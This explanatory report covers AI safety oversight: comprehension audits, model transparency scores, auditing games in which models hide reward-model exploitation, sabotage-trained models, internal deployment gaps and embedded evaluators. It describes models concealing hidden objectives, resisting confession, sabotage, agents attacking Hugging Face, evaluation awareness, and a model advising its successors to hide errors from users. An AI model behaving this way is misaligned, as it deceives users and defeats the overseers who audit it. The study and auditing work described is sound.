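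A certificate also leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a proof. As with the four colour theorem, they may know that a result is true without seeing why, and knowing why helps them with the next problem. But an engineer who only needs to use a certified formula understands it well enough for the decision at hand if she knows what it means and when it applies.

Most safety claims can't be formally proved, because nobody knows how to state them in mathematical terms. A programmer can sometimes prove that a program sorts any list into order, because that claim can be put into symbols. To prove that a model will not deceive its users, researchers would first need a definition of deception that covered every conversation the model might have, and then they would have to prove a fact about billions of weights that no person designed. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small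 networks, such as that slight changes to a picture will not alter the network's answer. Whether a model is safe also depends on how people use it, which is not a mathematical question. OpenAI warned that the results in its collection without formal proofs could contain errors, and the same is true of nearly all safety research, which also lacks them.

### AI agents that do safety research

Much research falls between these extremes because its results can be scored even though they have no proof. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed tests. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anyone can verify the speed by timing the code, even if they can't follow it.

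That month, Anthropic also published a trial in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is roughly the position people will be in if AI surpasses them. The score was the share of a gap that each method recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

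Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. In the invented example, these results would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour.

The comparison was uneven, since two people working normal hours would have put in about 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total. Anthropic also says that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which did much to make it possible to leave the rest to agents. A problem such as finding out whether a model has hidden goals has no known upper limit to measure results against.

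The trial compared scores but did not test whether the people in charge could explain why the agents' best method worked or predict when it would fail. A developer would need to be able to do both before using the method to supervise a powerful model, and the method's failure to transfer suggests that this understanding matters.

### Whether AI helps people understand or replaces their understanding

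AI may be the only way for people to keep up. It can explain unfamiliar code and point reviewers to the few lines that matter. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. Agents can label more neurons than any team of people could, and the Hugging Face investigators might never have found the falsified transcripts without agents. Safety research also needs to move as fast as the rest of the field. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for work that AI was driving. If agents do more safety work, people will have more tools and findings for understanding models.

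The opposite view is that people who delegate the work stop understanding it and eventually lose the ability to. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use a new programming library. Those who had AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced.

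The agents themselves may also be untrustworthy. Anthropic writes that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". If the agents doing safety research were misaligned too, their explanations could be wrong where people most needed to rely on them.

Both effects are probably real, and which is stronger depends on how people use the explanations. An engineer who approves a change after reading Claude's summary of it is relying on the summary instead of her own understanding. If she uses the summary to predict how the changed code will handle an unusual input, and then tries that input, she learns something about the code and also tests the summary. This takes longer, and *Level Up!* found no sign that using AI for review removes the problem of volume. A company under pressure to ship will drift towards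 approving changes on the basis of summaries unless something stops it.

### Asking people to show what they understand

Two proposals from 2026 would require people to show that they understand their work. In one, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it fails. The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. For each important aspect, at least one of them would have to be able to answer. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had put this right.

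Auditors would need only a modest sample to detect a widespread problem. If a share p of all projects would fail, and auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 99% chance takes 17 audits if p is 25%, and 90 if p is 5%. No company has tried the audits yet, even as a pilot.

The approach in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at the people who make the largest decisions, such as whether to deploy a system. Companies in dangerous industries often justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper observes that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, since they could hardly have written it otherwise, whereas an AI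 can now produce a coherent one that nobody understands.

They start from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account, in which understanding a topic means being committed to "a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information that is grounded in fact". The commitment must respond to reasons and evidence, and it must allow a person to draw nontrivial conclusions and perhaps act on them. This takes more than knowing a list of facts, but it doesn't require perfect accuracy, because Elgin allows for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but make the important structure easier to see. For example, physicists understand a great deal about gases by treating molecules as points that don't attract one another. On Elgin's account, that explanation can count as understanding if it is true enough for the purpose, even though Yampolskiy would have to call it inaccurate.

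Barrett and colleagues list four things that a decision-maker has to understand. They worked these out using an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people and whose chief executive wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The first is the argument that the resulting robots are safe. The second is the system in its context, which includes the agent, the engineers who oversee it and the factories where the robots work. The third is the decision itself, including what follows if she gets it wrong. The fourth is why she is facing this decision rather than a different one, because she could understand the other three and still be answering the wrong question.

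For each of the four, she would have to show five capabilities.

| Capability | What the decision-maker has to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence |
| Explain | Put the argument into her own words for someone who doubts it |
| Predict | Say what would happen to the case if the system, its use or the evidence changed |
| Challenge | Come up with plausible objections and spot simplifications that carry too much weight |
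| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible |

One suggested test is whether a person can find the logical flaw in a plausible argument from an AI. Another is whether they can defend the case without automated help.

No chief executive can master every detail, so the method lets her rely on other people if she says where she does so and why her trust is justified. She also keeps a register of what she doesn't fully understand, recording how far she understands each item and whether her decision depends on understanding it. Not knowing how a test works internally is harmless if only its result matters. But if she doesn't understand an assumption that the whole argument depends on, she has to learn about it, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or not make the decision.

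Four people tried the method over twelve weeks, playing experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp. They began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 model was not capable of scheming that could cause severe harm. The safety case was of limited use to RobotCorp because it covered only use inside Google, and because Barrett and colleagues took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, a hundred times the $10 million that RobotCorp was prepared to risk. The team eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in further safeguards and evidence.

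That result supports using the method to improve an argument, but it doesn't show that the method can tell a manager who understands from one who doesn't, because the team wrote the tests for people but never gave them to anyone. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how to justify long chains of trust, such as when a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

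At an AI developer, that chain may not end with anyone who understands the model. Bodkin and colleagues do not require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain it. Under Barrett and colleagues' method, staff would record this gap in the register, and the decision-maker would have to say whether her decision depended on it. If the model could deceive its overseers, her decision probably would depend on that gap, and she would have no expert to rely on.

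## What developers of closed models disclose, and what they may keep private

A chief executive who doesn't understand her company's model can at least question the people who built it. Customers and outside researchers mostly have to rely on what the company publishes, which is often not much. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclosed about their flagship models, and the average was 41 points out of 100. (A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT or Llama, that developers adapt to many uses.)

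### How the index scores a company

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its design, test results and risks, and the remaining 36 concern what happens after release. For example, a company earns one point for naming its five largest sources of licensed training data and another for publishing its policy on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith.

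The researchers first ask companies to report on themselves. In 2025, only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed, down from 74% the year before. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers had to collect the information themselves, using an AI agent to help search.

A high score means that a company discloses a lot, but this is only loosely related to how well outsiders can understand its model. A company gets as many points for publishing how much water it used in training as for describing the model's architecture in detail, although the water figure doesn't help anyone explain what the model does. A company also can't disclose an explanation of its model's behavior if it doesn't have one.

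### Why the average fell

AI companies' average transparency score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported these results in October 2026, when they were still the latest.

The fall looks worse than it was. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and raised the standard for several of them. They also added four companies, all with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been

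(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) / 9 ≈ 49

so the newcomers account for about half of the drop.

Some companies did become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. OpenAI lost 14 points, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. Of the six companies the index has covered every year, Meta and OpenAI were the most transparent in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025.

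IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, improved. IBM's 95 is the highest score any company has received. IBM is the only company that describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, and the only one that lets outsiders such as auditors see it. Because the scores vary so much, Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it. Customers probably matter too, since companies that sell mainly to businesses took the top three places. IBM also isn't a leader in building the most capable models, so it may have less to lose by being open.

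### Four subjects that companies avoid

According to Stanford HAI, the industry as a whole discloses very little about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and how that use affects society.

Training data can be a trade secret, and disclosing them can help someone sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. But secrecy about the data makes test results hard to interpret, because a model might do well on a test after seeing the answers in training. UK AISI suspected this might have happened with Astra's maths problems. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports.

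Legislators often use computing power to decide which models their strictest rules cover, so if a company doesn't disclose the figure, a regulator may be unable to tell whether the rules apply. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, also scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Researchers who wanted to know how heavily Astra relied on recurrent depth had to trust OpenAI's answer.

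Disclosure about use has improved since the index came out. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) draws on more than 150 sources to assess 13 organisations. It finds that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For instance, companies report child sexual abuse material that users generate or upload, but nobody outside the companies knows how often people misuse the models in other ways. The best companies had made only moderate progress in reporting incidents, and the rest had made little.

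Public incident records can't fill the gaps in what developers disclose, because they include only what someone has made public. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The rise could reflect more harm, wider use or better reporting.

Partnership on AI warns that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately. Private disclosure makes sense for a security flaw, because a company can tell a regulator about it without telling attackers. It is harder to defend for statistics on how often people misuse a model, since these would be of great interest to the public and would do little to help an attacker.

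### Research without the weights

According to Help Net Security, the most common way to release a notable model in 2025 was through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined what science loses when models are released this way. They collected 258 papers that needed a model's weights (242 counting each paper once) and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the ways researchers had used the models into eight categories.

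Five of the eight ways researchers use models are possible only with the weights: training a model further on general text, compressing it, combining it with other models, modifying it, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware. Two more, fine-tuning a model for a specific task and examining its internals, usually require the weights because companies allow only limited versions of them. The eighth, prompting, needs only black-box access. Nearly all the research on closed models consisted of prompting.

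This comparison shows what kinds of research closed models rule out, but not how much good research they prevent. Miller and colleagues selected the first group of papers because the research needed model weights, so it necessarily involved things that closed models don't permit. Much of that work also used small or old models. In 49 of the 258 cases, the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

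Even prompting is less informative than it seems. Michaelov and colleagues set out which conclusions each type of model can support.

| What the researcher wants to do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a feat is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Produce possible solutions that someone can then check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
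| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal computations | No | Sometimes |

Research on closed models could be sound in principle if companies made certain changes. Reliable measurements would require companies to let researchers choose an exact version of a model, and to promise to keep that version available and unchanged. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does this. Fair comparisons would also require companies to let researchers run the model without its hidden instructions and filters. Otherwise, a researcher who found one chatbot more polite than another might only have discovered that its developer had instructed it to be polite. To explain a model's behaviour, researchers would also need information that companies withhold, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

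By this standard, much useful work on closed models is unreliable. UK AISI and Apollo Research both tested Astra, whose weights were not public. Their findings about its behaviour are important, but researchers without similar access can't check them.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Anthropic has tested how well auditors can find what a model conceals. In an experiment published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it.

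The objective involved a common training method, in which developers train a language model to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that estimates how much people would like each answer. Reward models have quirks, and a language model may learn to exploit these instead of giving better answers. The experimenters trained their language model on invented documents that described 52 such quirks, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. The language model learned to exploit the quirks and to hide that it was doing so.

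This is the exercise in Amodei's essay, in which several teams succeeded. Some clues were available without looking inside the model. When an auditor had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it revealed something about the quirks in 1.2% of attempts. When it completed a passage that described the assistant in the third person, it did so in 11.4%. Even the lower rate is useful to a patient auditor, who would see at least one revealing answer in 100 attempts with a probability of

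1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

Developers can easily train a model to resist these tricks. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They taught the model the quirks, had another AI invent ways to make it confess to them, and trained it to resist those methods. Afterward, neither trick worked, and the model almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the quirk.

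The researchers had more success when they examined the model's internals. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that activated on the words where the model exploited a quirk, such as an unnecessary film recommendation. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

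The later *AuditBench* experiments show that access alone isn't enough to find a model's hidden behaviour. With no special tools, the auditing agent identified it about 37% of the time. The best black-box tools, which had a second AI write a wide variety of prompts, raised this above 50%. White-box tools helped mainly with easier models. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, a tool for asking questions about a model's activations raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools often produced good evidence that the agent ignored or misread, and an outsider with full access could fail in the same way.

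Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version of Anthropic's own audits in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who normally does these audits used them to identify all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found incriminating behaviour in the other two, but this was lost when it summarised so many transcripts. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

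The models trained for sabotage mostly behaved normally when they weren't working for Anthropic. On a sample of coding tasks from ordinary users, those trained in subtler sabotage did something blatantly destructive less than 1% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues warn that such models would be hard to recognise without examples of the company's internal work. An outside auditor with the weights of a dangerous model might therefore still miss the problem because they don't know enough about how the company uses it.

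### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders have even less chance of finding a problem in a model that its developer never releases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, Apollo Research, April 2025) warned that such models could become common. It predicted that companies would deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and might never offer some of them to customers.

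A developer may keep a model private if it can do the work of AI researchers. Those researchers are scarce and expensive, so the model may be worth more to its developer than to any customer. It can also help build a better model, which would help build the next, and the leading company could pull further ahead. Another reason is secrecy, since competitors can learn a lot from a model they can use.

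A model in internal use may also be more dangerous than the version that customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use internal "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A model that works on AI research may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Internal use produces none of the evidence that usually alerts outsiders to a problem, such as user complaints, independent researchers' tests and press reports.

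Stix and colleagues worry most about a scheming model that could influence the training of its successors, and about companies that gain great power before anyone notices. They recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use as well as before release, restrict which staff can use the most capable systems, and set up an oversight board. They also want companies to write system cards for internal models, share them with government agencies, and plan with governments for emergencies. Apollo tests models for scheming, so it might gain business from the first recommendation.

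Apollo's case about internal deployment rested mostly on forecasts, and Apollo admitted at the time that outsiders knew very little about the practice. Events have since supported it. Anthropic used unreleased models to speed up its research, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The public learned of that attack because Hugging Face, a victim outside OpenAI, disclosed it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the company could have decided how much to tell anyone.

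### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper examined how well new laws dealt with this as of January 2026. The European Union's AI Act works together with a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York passed the RAISE Act in December. Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the rules: what they cover, when companies must reassess a system, and what regulators can see.

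| Gap | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Exempts research, but the line between research and internal use is unclear | Covers "extensive" internal use without defining it | The same, but only for models with a connection to New York |
| Reassessment | When the company thinks a change has undermined its earlier safety assessment | Quarterly, plus changes that meet the company's own criteria | The same |
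| Information about internal models | Mainly a general description of safety procedures | Confidential summaries, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | Confidential summaries, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |

The AI Act exempts research and development done before a company puts a system on the market or into service. But its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. A model that writes code for its successor is doing both research and everyday work, so a company could argue that the exemption applies. The two American laws avoid this problem by naming internal use directly, but a company still has to guess how much use is "extensive".

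The rules on reassessment suit products that change only when a new version comes out. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then trains it a little more and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model might be much more capable, but if the company considered each change minor, it would not have had to report any of them before the next quarterly summary. The European Code requires reassessment when a model changes significantly, but the company also decides there what is significant.

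Regulators also have few ways to check what companies tell them. Both American laws require companies to summarize their risk assessments but not to share the test results behind them, and neither provides for independent verification. Only New York makes large developers register, so officials there at least know which companies to watch. Only California protects employees who work on serious risks if they report concerns. In Europe, companies owe regulators a detailed Model Report only when they put a model on the market. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but only for models that officials know about.

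AI companies could show regulators more, as companies in other industries do. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before a trial begins. Kwon and Casper accept that AI companies have real secrets to protect, but point out that regulators in other dangerous industries already check confidential information without publishing it.

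European regulators might also learn from Model Reports that a model has become harder to monitor. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that companies that sign the Code, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on sale. The report must cover the company's evaluations and safeguards and include any reports from external evaluators, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW argues that this turns the July 2025 request for monitorability results into an obligation. That seems to overstate the duty, which as TNW describes it covers evaluations in general. Inputs and outputs may also reveal little about a model that has stopped writing down its reasoning. Since the report goes to the AI Office, the public may not learn what it contains.

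These laws have had little time to work. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Office can request additional documents, but it can't request them for an internal model it doesn't know exists. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

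### Whether developers should publish the weights

Publishing a model's weights would solve several of these problems. Researchers could keep a fixed copy, run it without hidden instructions and look inside it. The main argument against publishing is that the developer permanently loses control of the model. OpenAI gives Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities only to vetted users, and after the attack on Hugging Face it deactivated and encrypted the model responsible. It could not restrict or deactivate a model that thousands of people had downloaded. People with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and no company can watch what they do with it.

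Companies also want to stop competitors from copying a model without paying to develop it. But a rival would gain little from some of the other information they keep secret, such as how often users reported a harmful answer or how far a test overlapped with the training data. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for weights and training methods than for most of what the index measures.

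Private weights can still be stolen, and a highly capable internal model is an attractive target for thieves, including foreign governments. Kwon and Casper describe good protections, such as using computers with no internet connection and strictly limiting who can use the model. These measures are expensive and slow down work, so companies in a race have reason to skimp on them.

The strongest argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes. inneratom-ai found a gap in Goodfire's neuron test without permission from Goodfire or Alibaba, because the model was open. But nobody outside OpenAI can check its explanation of why Astra became harder to monitor, because that would require access to the model and its training.

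However, people can have the weights and still not understand the model, as was the case with GPT-2 XL. Developers that release weights also don't always disclose much else. The index's five open-weight developers averaged 50 points and its eight closed ones averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs greatly raised the open-weight average. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included full information about the training data. Some developers do disclose more, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

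Researchers who depend on open models also study systems that are some months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the average gap is about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on METR's time horizons, is 4.4 months. The horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months in Mozilla's analysis, so at any given time they could handle tasks longer than open models could by a factor of

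2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

A delay of a few months matters little for research into methods, such as how to label neurons. It matters more when a new model differs sharply from the last one, as Astra did in its control over its own reasoning. Open models might not show the same change until closed ones have been in use for months. The gap may also be wider than these estimates, because they compare open models with publicly known closed models, and companies may be using more capable ones internally.

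According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Developers who keep their weights private can still give researchers more access. They could keep old versions available, as Michaelov and colleagues suggest, so that others can repeat earlier work. Miller and colleagues point out that they could also offer an API that gives much more control over a closed model and a better view of its internals. Companies have been reluctant to do this because more access makes it easier to steal their technology. They could reduce that risk by limiting this access to selected researchers in secure facilities, but they would then have to choose the researchers or let someone else do it.

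## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let selected outsiders work inside their offices. These embedded evaluators belong to other organisations but assess a developer's models from inside the company, ideally with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has given a team from METR access to most of what its own risk staff can see. OpenAI has agreed to pilots with four organisations, on narrower terms than its chief executive had promised.

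### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. By that stage the developer has finished most of the training, may have used the model internally for months, and has strong commercial reasons to release it on time. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that some evaluators argue a review at the end can miss behaviour that appears during training or internal use. A pre-release review would not have covered the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

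Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes late tests even weaker. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access. O'Brien argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that policymakers should standardise outsiders' access.

Records from training help because they don't depend on how the finished model behaves in a test. In the experiment Bronson Schoen described, an evaluator with only the final version of the model would have read harmless-looking text. An evaluator who could also test earlier versions would have seen that the model used to write about its scorer's wishes.

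UK AISI suggests testing a model whenever its risk may have risen, rather than only once. The risk could rise when a model in training outperforms the previous best, when a developer connects a released model to new tools such as web search, or when outside research gives users new ways to draw out a model's abilities.

Evaluators also learn little about a company by testing its model. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack and resumed their hacking tests anyway. To find a weakness like that, an evaluator has to see how staff respond to warnings and who can stop a test.

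Apollo Research also suggests that outsiders could check claims that a company can't prove publicly without revealing trade secrets. For example, a company may say that its training did not reward scheming, and an outsider could examine the training records and publish only the conclusion. Apollo adds that outsiders could build up expertise in detecting scheming and use it at several companies, though only if such assessments become normal. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but an independent evaluator has less to gain from a favourable answer than the developer does.

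### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In the 12 September essay that called for slower AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Ten days later, OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to use. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these included time to fix problems before the assessors published them. Security researchers often give software companies this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about how a company makes decisions, because attackers couldn't exploit it.

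On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a commitment to independent assessment. The accord has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. Anthropic also announced in September that it was working on an arrangement with Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's AI business. The arrangement would cover evaluations, attempts to make models misbehave, and checks on whether models act as intended.

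The details were harder to agree on. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that the same information can be valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging a model's risks. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

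OpenAI's commitment came into question that month, when it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the first author of the July 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability and had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the three later expressed concern that OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI describes its programme as a beginning, saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. The researchers' concern doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them, but Korbak's dismissal is still significant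 because he knew from experience what outside investigators need.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave. The company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

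### What each evaluator may see and publish

Anthropic divides its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some of it. Those in the third tier also get access like an employee's, and so far only METR has it.

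METR's six people have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about a few forbidden subjects. OpenAI's agreements instead list what each evaluator may use.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
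|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Access | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk teams have | Agreed models and periods, including training data and unfinished versions | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
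| Contact with staff | Open, except on forbidden subjects | Staff authorised by OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR at Anthropic. The first two would rarely matter for judging how a model behaves, but architecture can matter. The dispute over Astra was partly about whether recurrent depth had made its reasoning harder to monitor. If Anthropic adopted a similar design, METR could measure the effect on monitorability but might not be able to establish the cause.

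Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation will study at least one internal-only model and read raw chains of thought, but may publish results only about released models. Under such a rule, Transluce could have discovered the tendencies of the model that led the Hugging Face attack without being able to tell the public. Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. The committee may act on the report, but outsiders won't know what it contained.

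Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing, provides equipment and workspace, and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

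METR has a different role at OpenAI than at Anthropic. In one assessment, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample versions of the model, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring logs. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would examine the monitors. OpenAI described the planned scope as "less expansive" than METR's proposal in a footnote to its announcement, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

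Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor training runs and trace unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some of them. The Hugging Face reports lacked this kind of study, but helping a company debug its models is different from judging them on behalf of the public.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will investigate subversion, which means a model's attempts to weaken the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a possible example from OpenAI's research. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

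OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on four claims to test:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

For the first claim, Apollo can examine code, training data, and records of reinforcement learning that include the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. It can also question versions of the model saved during training. One way to use this material would be to compare rewards. Suppose that a model attempts the same task many times and sometimes disables a safety check along the way. If those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 and the others earn 0.6, the incentive is

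0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2

in favour of disabling the check, and training will tend to strengthen the habit. The comparison has to be within one task. Otherwise, a model that disabled checks mostly on easy tasks could appear to gain from it when it would have scored well anyway.

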